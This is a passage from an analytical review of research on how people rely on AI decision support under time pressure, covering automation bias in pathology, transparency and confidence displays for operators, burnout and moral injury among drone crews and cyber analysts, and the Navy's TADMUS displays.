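If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI gives 40% and she then changes her estimate to 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's figure, so her reliance is 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), also gives figures for the reversals alone, 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

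This measure treats movement towards good and bad advice alike, so a higher score can be an improvement. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. It was less helpful at the 25% line, where correct advice led people to fix only 29 mistakes, compared with the 38 reversals from right to wrong. An AI can evidently bring estimates closer to the truth on average and still move more people to the wrong side of a line that matters for treatment.

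Even the 7% may not all be automation bias, because people do not always give the same estimate when they see an image twice. A pathologist who estimated 27% the first time might estimate 23% two weeks later without any help. If the AI's estimate was also below 25%, this would count as a reversal caused by the AI. A comparison group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often estimates change this way.

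### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as reliance. Salatino and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey's baggage experiments among the evidence that time pressure may increase overreliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiments as an example of people relying less on software when time is short. Poorer performance alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, because a hurried screener could do worse either by accepting more wrong advice or by rejecting more correct advice.

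Small samples explain some of the rest. The pathology study found 19 reversals in each condition, too few to establish that the deadline made no difference. Even if every case were independent, the true rate under the countdown could be anything from about half to nearly twice the rate without it. The clearest positive result, a rise of 18 points in Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, is also imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 7 to 29 points.

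How researchers assign deadlines may matter as much as how many people they test. Before their larger experiment, Swaroop and colleagues ran one in which 159 people switched between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice came first, people followed bad advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed, so the blocks without timers were no longer a fair comparison. The students in the 2010 drone study also kept habits they had learned under time pressure. The Belgian participants, the pathologists and the baggage screeners all worked under both time limits, so those experiments may have underestimated the effect of deadlines.

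The studies also differed in how easy the advice was to check. In the Belgian task, people attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly called for it. Half of those decisions had a 4-second limit, so people must have attacked in at least about 92% of the hurried ones. Four seconds was evidently enough to understand a clear case. If the wrong suggestions in the preprint were as obvious as it describes, a shorter deadline was unlikely to make people miss them. People who followed such advice with plenty of time were probably not using that time to check it, so taking it away would change nothing. By contrast, the alien puzzles took an unaided person 86 seconds without a timer, so a 60-second limit could cut into the time for checking.

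By that measure, the time ratio for the suggested limit in the alien experiment is 1.4. Time ratios for the other tasks would be more useful than their deadlines, since 4.5 seconds may be ample for a nearly empty bag but far too short for a full one. Pathologists usually estimate tumour cells at a glance, so 10 seconds may have been only a little less than they normally take. Without the AI, the countdown increased their average error by less than 2 points.

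Expertise could also have protected the specialists. Those with more years in the job relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their own estimates. But the experiments with specialists also had fewer participants than the one with online volunteers and tested each person under both time limits, so they can't show that expertise is why the deadline had no visible effect on the number of mistakes.

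Where researchers found that deadlines increased reliance on AI, having less time to look seems a more likely cause than stress, because stress alone did not increase reliance overall in an experiment by McGuire and Bernkopf. They put half of their mostly military participants through a stressful procedure, then had everyone predict the next number in a sequence without time pressure. Each person answered, saw the advice of an AI that was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and answered again. Stress had no overall effect on how often people switched to the AI's answer. Among men who did not know they were earning money for correct answers, the stressed ones relied on the more accurate AI less than the calm ones did, which is the opposite of the usual prediction, but this subgroup was small and the result could be chance.

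Most of these deadlines also differ from the ones operators face. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a pathologist's time pressure comes from the number of cases waiting rather than from a countdown on each. An officer with 80 detections in her queue can spend five minutes on a doubtful one and a few seconds on each of the next ten. A strict limit on every image would prevent her from dividing her time this way, whether well or badly. The participants with the alien puzzles could overrun the 60 seconds on a hard case and make up the time on others. Even so, with the advice on screen from the start, time pressure made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong or second-best.

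## What explanations and confidence ratings cost the operator

An operator is more likely to catch a wrong recommendation if she can see the reasons for it, but reasons take time to read. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to check a recommendation without an explanation. With one, she needs 16 seconds, 6 to read it and 10 to check the recommendation. She can finish either way if she has 25 seconds, but not if she has 12. In the 12-second case, the explanation lowers the ratio of time needed to time available from 1.67 to 1.33, but reading it leaves her only 6 seconds for a 10-second check.

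She might also read the explanation, find it convincing and skip the check altogether.

### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how much a system shows of its reasoning, confidence and predicted outcomes. Researchers often divide it into three levels, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The paper adapted the levels from a theory of situation awareness, which is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

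Suppose that software recommends which of two unmanned vehicles should search a stretch of coast:

| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal and proposed action | Send the drone, not the boat, along the route on the map. |
| 2 | Its reasons and constraints | Speed matters most on this mission. The boat is closer but slower, and the drone has enough fuel to return. |
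| 3 | The predicted outcome and its uncertainty | The drone should arrive in 12 minutes. A headwind could add 4 minutes, and the wind report is three hours old. |

An operator who knows that the commander now cares more about secrecy than speed could reject the plan after reading level 2. One who has just heard about a storm would see from level 3 that the software was using an old forecast. Level 1 alone would not reveal either problem.

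Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency because the operator has more to read. Software could offset some of this by calculating the outcomes for her. They suggested that transparency levels 1 and 3 might be enough when time is short. They added that transparency should not always increase trust, since an operator who learns that the software is unreliable should trust it less.

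### Better decisions, but few extra errors caught

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) found that greater transparency improved operators' performance without the expected rise in workload. Response times did not increase either. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with software that offered a preferred plan and an alternative. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the software was wrong on three of every eight. It erred because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. Explanations may be especially useful against such errors, because they let the operator see that the software has left out something she knows.

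In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants also chose vehicles for missions, and could check the software's advice with a calculator if they accepted a financial penalty. People who had more transparency checked less often, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload was no different. When more money was at stake, participants checked more, rejected more of the wrong advice, reported more workload and took longer. Greater transparency eliminated the extra time.

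Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable if the explanation gave people the information they would otherwise have worked out with the calculator. However, the explanation comes from the same software as the recommendation and may contain the same mistake, so it is a less independent check than the calculator.

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied this problem in a series of experiments with a similar task. Students choose between two vehicles by comparing arrival times, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. The importance of each factor varies between missions, and conditions such as rain can change a vehicle's scores. With low transparency, the display shows how much weight the software gives each factor. With high transparency, it also shows which vehicle the software rates better on each factor, with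 bar charts of how it calculated the scores. If the software has not accounted for rain, the rain symbol is missing from the chart, but the student still has to look at the map to notice the omission.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions with software that was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, they accepted more of the correct advice, made correct decisions faster and rated their workload lower. They did not reject more of the wrong advice.

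*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments and found the same pattern. This is good evidence about the vehicle task but weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because all six experiments came from the same research programme.

Overall accuracy can rise even if people get worse at rejecting wrong advice. In one of the six experiments, high transparency raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 88% to 92%. The software was right on 80% of missions, so this added about three correct decisions in every 100. The share of wrong advice that people rejected would have had to fall by 16 percentage points to cancel out that gain, but it did not change significantly.

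Results from other experiments varied more. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice. It also describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told participants in advance how reliable the software would be. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software, but not from the more reliable software. People may examine the reasons closely only when they expect a mistake, which would also fit the 2016 experiment, in which the software was wrong more than a third of the time.

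A recommendation may discourage people from examining the reasons behind it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this by giving people the extra information with and without a recommendation. In this task, people without a recommendation scrutinised the information more and judged its accuracy better, but they took longer and chose the right vehicle less often.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the software was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display. These messages did not help them use the advice more accurately.

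### Twelve seconds instead of 25

Tatasciore and Loft tested whether transparency could make up for a shorter deadline. Their participants also accepted or rejected advice about which vehicle to send, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. If a mission takes the same time to assess, the shorter deadline slightly more than doubles the time ratio.

With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher, even though they spent about half as long on each mission. Greater transparency improved accuracy, and people trusted the software more and found it easier to use. But it did not reduce the shorter deadline's negative effect on accuracy or workload, so an organisation that halves the time for a decision cannot count on a better explanation to compensate.

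In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the improvement with transparency also came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice. Bar charts that show one vehicle ahead on every factor can quickly reassure a hurried person that the advice is sound. Finding a missing symbol requires a comparison with the map, which someone in a hurry might skip.

Chen and colleagues suggest that operators in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. The experiment does not test this, because it compared less transparency with more. Leaving out the reasons would save reading time, but it would also remove the evidence an operator needs when the software has misunderstood the purpose of the mission.

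### Why the average cost is close to zero

Reviews have generally associated greater transparency with more accurate use of software, and have found no increase in the time people take or in their workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes several studies in which people responded faster and one in which they got better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones.

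An experiment with professional navigators seems to contradict the finding about time. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations, using a display with four levels of transparency. Greater transparency improved their situation awareness without increasing their workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful about using such displays where time is critical.

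The results may differ partly because the experiments timed different tasks. The navigators had to understand the system, while the students only had to choose a vehicle, which they could do without fully understanding the software's reasons. The students also had less arithmetic to do with the high-transparency display, because its bar charts showed each vehicle's scores already adjusted for the rain. With the simpler display, they had to work out the adjustment themselves.

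The published decision times are also a poor measure of how long it takes to catch an error. In the 2024 and 2025 vehicle experiments, they include only correct decisions, and most of those are acceptances of correct advice. Suppose the software is right on 80 of 100 missions, and people accept 92% of its correct advice and reject 70% of its wrong advice. They make about 88 correct decisions, of which 74 are acceptances and 14 are rejections. If a fuller display makes each acceptance 2 seconds faster and each rejection 5 seconds slower, the average correct decision becomes nearly a second faster. The display would appear to save time even though it slowed the rejections that prevent accidents. These figures are invented, but researchers could test for the effect by publishing separate times for acceptances and rejections.

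The benefit of transparency also depends on practice. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students completed three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, students given high transparency did no better than those given low transparency. By the third, they were faster and better at telling correct advice from wrong. An operator who first sees a display in an emergency may therefore get little benefit from it.

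### What a confidence rating adds

A confidence rating is much quicker to read than an explanation, and it can direct the operator's checks to the advice most likely to be wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested this idea by showing about half of the students whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned beforehand that these words meant 90% and 60%.

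The two ratings were about equally common, so in 100 missions the software made about 5 errors when its confidence was rated high and 20 when it was rated moderate. A student who checked only the moderate-confidence half could in principle have caught four-fifths of the errors.

Yet the ratings had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time or workload. When the software was only somewhat confident, rather than highly confident, the students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so they were more sceptical but no better at telling which advice was wrong. They also took longer to decide and rated their workload higher. These differences roughly cancelled out over the whole experiment.

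When advice is right 60% of the time, always rejecting it leads to more errors than always following it. Of 50 such recommendations, 30 are correct, so a student who always chose the other vehicle would be right only 20 times. Rejecting advice helps when a low confidence rating means that the advice is usually wrong. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft, and the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw these ratings showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. Some reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was correct.

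The design of the vehicle task may have limited the benefit of the ratings. Each mission had its own 25-second limit, so students could not go quickly through high-confidence recommendations to leave more time for low-confidence ones, as an officer with a queue of detections can. The 2024 paper also notes that graded alarms had helped people in earlier studies in which they had another task to do. Its ratings were accurate because the experimenters had set the error rates to match them. Overconfident ratings would steer an operator's checks away from some of the software's errors.

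The form of a rating can also mislead. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, whereas a change in odds from 19:1 to 99:1 looks like a fivefold increase. Both describe the same change, a fall in errors from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. They suggest ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities, but acknowledge that the best method is not yet settled.

### Letting operators choose

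If explanations take effort to read, operators could ask for them only when they need them. Tatasciore and colleagues expected that people who asked for the fuller, high-transparency display would read it more carefully. In their first experiment, 73 students previewed each mission for 6 seconds and rated its difficulty, and in one part they then chose between low and high transparency. In the second, 88 students started with low transparency and could switch to high at any point during a mission.

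| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with high transparency chosen | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

Students in the first experiment tended to choose high transparency for missions they had rated as harder, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Being able to choose did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time. It also came with a higher workload in the first experiment, perhaps because choosing is an extra task, but this result was not repeated in the second.

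The students may have been poor judges of when they needed help. It is hard to test this by comparing their results with and without the fuller display, because they tended to use it on the harder missions. The fuller display did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either experiment, even when students could not choose which display they saw, so they may have had little to gain by choosing well. Trained operators might choose differently, and the students were still improving when the experiments ended.

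### From the analyst to the minister

A minister deciding whether to authorise a military operation may never see the software's output. An intelligence analyst weighs it against other sources and writes an assessment, which has to convey how uncertain the conclusions are. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how British analysts should do this when AI, including large language models, has contributed to the intelligence. The researchers work with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was one of the bodies that commissioned the study.

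Researchers interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, individually or in groups. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, using invented output from a machine learning system. Officials were generally more confident that AI could identify an event than that it could determine its cause. They were also more willing to trust AI findings that non-AI sources supported.

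Finding other sources to corroborate AI output takes analysts time. Hughes and colleagues warn that checking the output by hand could use up the time the software had saved. They cite an estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. At eight hours a day, 45 days is 360 hours. An analyst who used 450 AI outputs a year would lose all of that time if she spent 48 minutes corroborating each one. Accurate source citations would shorten the work, and Hughes and colleagues consider them necessary for analysts to verify a language model's output.

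An analyst can't simply copy the software's confidence score into her assessment, because errors can build up when one model's output feeds another. A biased model can also lead an agency to collect equally biased data, and then give higher confidence scores to its predictions about that data. British analysts already use a standard scale of probability terms and a separate rating of their confidence in the analysis. Hughes and colleagues recommend adding standard wording for the limitations of AI.

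One proposal is to give ministers information in layers, so that they are not overloaded with technical detail. The assessment itself would be clear to a non-specialist, and information about the system's performance and limitations would be available on request. Experts would also offer short, optional briefings just before meetings about high-stakes decisions that depend on AI. The organisation that produces the assessment would remain responsible for evaluating error rates, so analysts rather than ministers would do most of the checking.

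In the vehicle experiments, students did not ask for more detail significantly more often on high-risk missions, which gives some reason to doubt that people will ask when it matters most. Ministers have far more at stake than a student's bonus, and they have staff who can ask on their behalf. But the evidence from Hughes and colleagues comes from interviews and a single exercise, in which officials knew that researchers were watching them. It is a better guide to what officials want than to whether optional briefings would lead them to question a wrong assessment.

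## Stress over weeks and years of AI-assisted work

Experiments on deadlines and explanations measure minutes or hours of work, so they can't show how a job affects people over years. Researchers can't assign volunteers to a stressful job for that long, so they rely mostly on surveys and medical records, which show who is unwell but seldom establish the cause.

AI decision support could cause lasting strain in several ways. An operator may spend whole shifts watching a system that rarely fails, or work for months at a pace the software sets. She may also have to answer for decisions she had too little time or information to judge. This strain could lead to burnout, in which people become exhausted by their work and mentally withdraw from it. They may also find it harder to concentrate or control their emotions.

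### Watching for rare failures

In psychology, vigilance is the ability to pay attention to something monotonous for a long time, according to *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*. It can decline when the task is demanding or the working period is long, as *ICA-Derived EEG Correlates to Mental Fatigue, Effort, and Workload* explains in connection with air traffic control.

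People rate monitoring as hard work. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* cites workload scores that Grier and colleagues compiled from 174 monitoring tasks. The average was 52 out of 100, compared with 42 for driving a car. This is plausibly because operators have no cue on the screen for when to look harder, so they must make an effort to stay attentive. The scores varied widely, though, and some of the tasks involved detecting speech or changes in a display, which may be busier than waiting for software to fail.

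These scores describe how a task felt at the time, so they don't show that monitoring harms people in the long run. However, drone crews have named sustained vigilance as one of their main sources of stress at work.

### Work at a pace set by the machine

Occupational psychologists often explain strain as an imbalance between a job's demands and its resources. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to drone personnel. Demands include conflict between work and family, while resources include training, equipment and support from colleagues. AI decision support can add to both, because it is equipment that also creates work.

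A small excess of demand matters more over a month than over a day. Suppose a cyber security analyst has a time ratio of 1.05, so an eight-hour shift brings 8 hours and 24 minutes of work. She can easily make up 24 minutes once. Over 20 shifts, the excess adds up to a full extra shift of work, and she must either stay late or check less.

Even a ratio below 1 may leave little time to recover. At 0.8 she has 96 minutes of slack in a shift, but at 0.95 only 24. If she can choose when to take the next alert, she can still rest after a difficult one. She loses that control if the software assigns alerts and her manager measures how quickly she closes them. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists low autonomy among the causes of burnout in security teams, along with long hours and lack of recognition.

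### What drone crews report

US Air Force drone crews provide some of the best long-term evidence about people who watch screens for hours and take part in decisions to kill. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares two surveys of Predator and Reaper crews based in the United States. Crew members counted as highly distressed if they scored at least 63 out of 180 on a questionnaire about symptoms such as anger, poor sleep and trouble getting along with others. A second questionnaire covered post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a traumatic event leaves a person with intrusive memories, avoidance and heightened alertness for more than a month.

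| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 670 | 1,094 |
| Estimated response rate | 39% | 49% |
| High distress | about 20% | 10.7% |
| High PTSD symptom score | 5% | 1.6% |
| Worked more than 50 hours a week | 35% | 39% |
| More than 24 months in post | 64% | 42% |

In both years, crews blamed short staffing, long hours and rotating shifts for their stress. In 2010 they also mentioned family duties, badly designed control stations, inefficient computer procedures and the effort of monitoring video and audio continuously. In 2012 extra administrative work was among the main complaints, and nobody in that survey named combat as a top source of stress.

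Combat may still have harmed the crews. The survey invitation said the results would help commanders understand the sources of distress, which gave people a reason to name problems that commanders could fix. Long hours also expose crews to more violence on screen, as Chappelle and colleagues acknowledge. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely to report high distress, but the survey cannot separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of what they saw.

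Shift workers and people with more than two years in the job were also about twice as likely to report high distress. The shift-work result does not isolate night work. The paper describes 82% of the 2012 respondents as working swing (evening) or night shifts. However, *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives a more detailed breakdown of what appears to be the same survey, in which about 356 of these people worked 8-hour or 12-hour day shifts.

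The fall in distress between the surveys is encouraging but hard to explain. By 2012 the Air Force had placed psychologists with security clearances in active-duty units, and some commanders had made shifts more predictable. The respondents were also newer to the job. If long service doubles the risk of high distress, their shorter service alone would have reduced the rate from 20% to about 17%, so something else must explain most of the fall. The survey method also changed, from paper forms given out at group meetings in 2010 to an online survey in 2012.

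Estimates of PTSD depend on the threshold. In the second paper, 47 of 1,084 respondents (4.3%) reported a pattern of symptoms that met the diagnostic criteria, but only 17 of them also had a high total score. Medical records had shown that fewer than 1% of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis and received treatment for it. Estimates for troops returning from war ranged from 4% to 18%, so the 4.3% was at the low end. About a third of the respondents had at least moderate trouble sleeping, which shift work could cause without any trauma.

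Respondents who worked at least 51 hours a week had more than double the risk of meeting the PTSD criteria, as did those who had spent at least 25 months in post. But together these two factors explained only about 3% of the variation, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers included all the other factors. A quarter of respondents had previously deployed to combat, and the researchers did not ask which traumatic events people had experienced, so some symptoms may have been unrelated to drones.

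### Medical records and other groups of operators

US Army drone operators were 34% less likely than other enlisted soldiers to receive a new PTSD diagnosis, according to *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022). The study used Army records to follow 678,548 enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 who worked as drone operators at some point. The 34% figure is adjusted for factors such as age, length of service and time since combat.

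However, operators were also 35% less likely to be screened for PTSD, possibly because they had fewer symptoms or because they and their doctors were less likely to suspect a problem. Among soldiers who were screened, operators' adjusted scores did not differ significantly from those of other soldiers. Nelson and colleagues adjusted for screening when they compared diagnoses, but this could not identify cases that were never diagnosed.

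*The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), a much smaller Israeli study, surveyed 41 drone operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average depression and anxiety scores were below the levels that indicate a disorder. A few operators could still have had severe symptoms, and the sample was too small to estimate how common such cases are.

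Imagery analysts are more like the users of software such as Maven than pilots are, because they interpret video and photographs without flying the aircraft. *Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of analysts in the US Air Force's intelligence network about stress, burnout and PTSD. The 2014 comparison of drone crews cites this survey and one of military cyber operators as evidence that practical problems such as long hours and shift work were also the main complaints in those jobs.

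The drone surveys recorded hours, shifts and time in post, but not which decision support software people used. They are therefore much stronger evidence for changing staffing and rosters than for any conclusion about AI.

### Burnout in cyber defence

Cyber security staff also work shifts and face staff shortages, but they don't see people die. *Cyber Exodus* (Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies of burnout in these jobs. In one, 44% of 50 practitioners reported severe work-related stress and burnout, and 60% said they were unlikely to tell management about such problems. Another linked burnout among incident responders to poor sleep and job demands, and identified the unpredictable timing of incidents as a leading cause of stress. A 2015 observational study of a corporate security centre attributed burnout to human, technical and managerial problems that built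 up over time.

False alarms may not be the main problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) lists them among the causes of burnout, along with workload and poor management support. But it cites a study by Kokulu and colleagues as an exception, because participants did not see false alarms as a primary issue. They complained more about conflicts with the organisation, such as managers who cared about performance figures while analysts wanted usable tools. Where such conflicts are the main complaint, software that halved the number of false alarms might bring little relief, especially if managers then doubled the number of alerts they expected each analyst to close.

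Mehjabin and colleagues studied posts in five online forums between 2018 and April 2026 because many staff hide burnout from employers. They used a language model to look for signs of burnout and found at least one sign in 12,237 of 354,861 posts (3.4%). Of the posts that expressed exhaustion, 58% mentioned inadequate resources. Posts that expressed mental distance, meaning indifference or cynicism about work, more often mentioned disillusionment with technology or a conflict of values, and were not significantly linked to inadequate resources.

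Mental distance was also the symptom most often accompanied by plans to leave. Among posts with a single symptom, 41% of those expressing mental distance mentioned leaving, compared with 21% of those expressing exhaustion. If the two symptoms have different causes, AI that reduces the workload might help exhausted analysts without making disillusioned ones more likely to stay.

The researchers also tested whether posts about burnout increased in the weeks after severe software flaws were disclosed, when staff must hurry to repair their systems. Almost all the tests found no significant link, and the researchers judged that the single positive result was to be expected by chance. This fits the idea that burnout builds up slowly, although weekly counts could not detect such a process directly.

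The 3.4% is not a rate of burnout in the profession, because people choose what to post and one person can post many times. About three-quarters of the posts came from a forum for system administrators, who often handle security but may never work through a queue of alerts. Human coders also disagreed fairly often about mental distance. The study did not record which writers used AI.

### When automation removes tedious work

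Drone crews complain about some work that software could take over. A program that drafts reports could reduce administrative duties, and one that monitors an empty road could spare an analyst hours of monotony. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* provides some evidence from hospitals, though not from AI decision support, that better tools make monitoring easier. Average workload was 55 with conventional patient monitoring and 40 with displays that show the patient's condition more visually. That is about a quarter lower, and roughly the workload of driving a car.

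*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* describes AI automation as a "potential relief" from overload and suggests that it can speed up detection and response. Faster responses would not show that analysts are less tired, however. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with an automated aid did not rate the work as easier than students without one did.

The effect of software on an analyst's stress also depends on how she spends the time it saves. Suppose she watches one video feed for eight hours, and ten minutes of it show violence. If she instead reviews violent scenes that software has selected from 12 such feeds, she will see two hours of violence in a shift. Her work will be less boring but could be more distressing. Her organisation could instead use the saved time to give her breaks or shorter hours. If it cuts staff, it may recreate the shortage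 that crews in both drone surveys named as a leading source of stress.

None of these surveys measured strain before and after a unit adopted AI, so it is reasonable to hope that AI benefits operators' health, but there is no direct evidence that it does. The claim that AI causes burnout is weaker for the same reason. A convincing study would introduce the software in some units before others and record hours, shifts, staffing and exposure to violence in all of them.

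Such a study would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of operators with high distress from 11% without the software to 8% with it. That is more people than answered the 2012 survey across 17 squadrons. Detecting a fall by half would take only about 400 in each group. Comparing average distress scores could also be more sensitive than counting people above a threshold.

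The defence budget law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the US military to study the psychological effects of piloting drones in combat, according to Air Force Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the final draft of the bill covered analysts as well as drone operators, and included burnout and moral injury along with PTSD. If researchers also record which units use AI, they could begin to separate its effects from those of the rest of the job.

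### Moral injury and shared responsibility

Moral injury is the guilt, shame, anger or loss of meaning that can follow when people do or witness something they believe is wrong, or feel betrayed. An analyst who was never in physical danger could suffer it after approving a strike that killed a child.

Colon Rivera and colleagues studied moral injury in about 380 US Air Force drone personnel, asking how often they had experienced 16 kinds of combat event remotely. Moral injury was linked especially strongly to events that involved civilians and to events for which people felt responsible. Overall, exposure to combat events was linked about twice as strongly to moral injury as support from colleagues or leaders was. Support from leaders was linked mainly to feelings of betrayal.

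These results may be compatible with the 2012 survey, in which nobody named combat as a top source of stress, because the two studies used different questions. A person may complain mostly about night shifts and still feel guilty about a particular strike. Part of the newer result may also come from the questionnaire, which covers exposure to events that people consider wrong. Anyone who has watched civilians die is therefore likely to score higher, whether or not the memory still troubles them.

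AI could make moral injury worse by giving operators more decisions and less time to judge each one, while leaving them responsible for the results. Johnson argues in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* that decision support speeds up operations and may weaken people's moral agency by encouraging them to rely too much on its output. An operator who learns that she approved a strike on a school might blame herself for not checking, even if she had only seconds to do so.

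The opposite argument is that sharing a decision with software protects the person making it. Chappelle and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,700 US soldiers in which feeling responsible for killing was associated with PTSD symptoms. The Belgian drone experiment found that people felt slightly less responsible when an AI advised them, so AI might reduce this source of distress. But participants gave these ratings immediately after simulated decisions, and nobody tested whether the lower ratings would protect someone months after a real death.

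An operator who blames the software for a civilian's death may feel less guilt but more betrayal, because she may also blame the commanders who told her to trust it. She would also be worse off if AI halved the distress from each strike but tripled the number of strikes she took part in, assuming that distress adds up across strikes.

Research has not settled how AI affects moral injury. Preliminary findings in an Australian Army paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, suggest that some ethical worries about image recognition software are premature and that some of the optimism may be unfounded, but they concern ethical decision-making rather than moral injury. *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems* calls for research into whether AI could reduce moral injury among medical staff who have limited resources to treat casualties. Inexperienced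 medics might benefit because the software would give them expertise they lack. A targeting officer who receives more targets but no better evidence would not have that advantage.

Some would object to AI making killing easier to live with, even if it could. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, argues that decisions to kill should remain emotionally difficult because empathy and caution restrain violence. An operator who felt less responsible might suffer less but also approve a strike she would otherwise have questioned. This objection does not apply to the exhaustion that drone crews associated with short staffing and long hours, because a commander can reduce it without making killing easier.

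## Design and training methods that reduce the load

A commander can relieve exhausted operators by adding staff or shortening shifts. Designers and instructors can also reduce the load by changing what operators see, which tasks the software does and how people practise. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Office of Naval Research sponsored work on new displays and training through the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme.

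### The TADMUS displays

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes tests of the Navy's existing equipment in which experienced officers lost track of the situation. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first judgment of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

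The new displays meant officers had to remember less of this themselves. One graphed an aircraft's altitude and distance over time. Another showed the actions that standing orders required and the best period for each. A third listed the assumptions behind the current threat assessment and the evidence for and against it. The designers chose not to filter the data heavily or to automate the decision.

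On the Vincennes, a graph of the airliner's climb might have corrected the reports that it was descending. But it would not have helped anyone who looked up the airliner's old track number, because the graph would have shown a different aircraft that really was descending.

Eight expert Navy teams tested an early version in simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and ships. Each team did two scenarios with the new displays beside its usual ones and two with the usual ones alone. At set moments, researchers asked which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the new displays, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not near the end, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams using the new displays were also more likely to take timely defensive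 action against imminent threats.

A display that prompts quicker defence could also lead a crew to fire on an airliner sooner. Morrison and colleagues do not report whether any team engaged a neutral aircraft by mistake. The officers thought the list of evidence would help prevent such errors, but they used it less than the displays meant for quick decisions. The researchers lacked the resources to test each display separately.

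According to the paper's abstract, the displays lowered workload, but the results include no measure of it. Team members exchanged sensor data by voice less often, which suggests the displays saved some talking. But the captain and the tactical action officer, who helps direct the ship's defence, had another screen to watch. Observers who checked once a minute found them attending to it 66% of the time.

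### The TADMUS training

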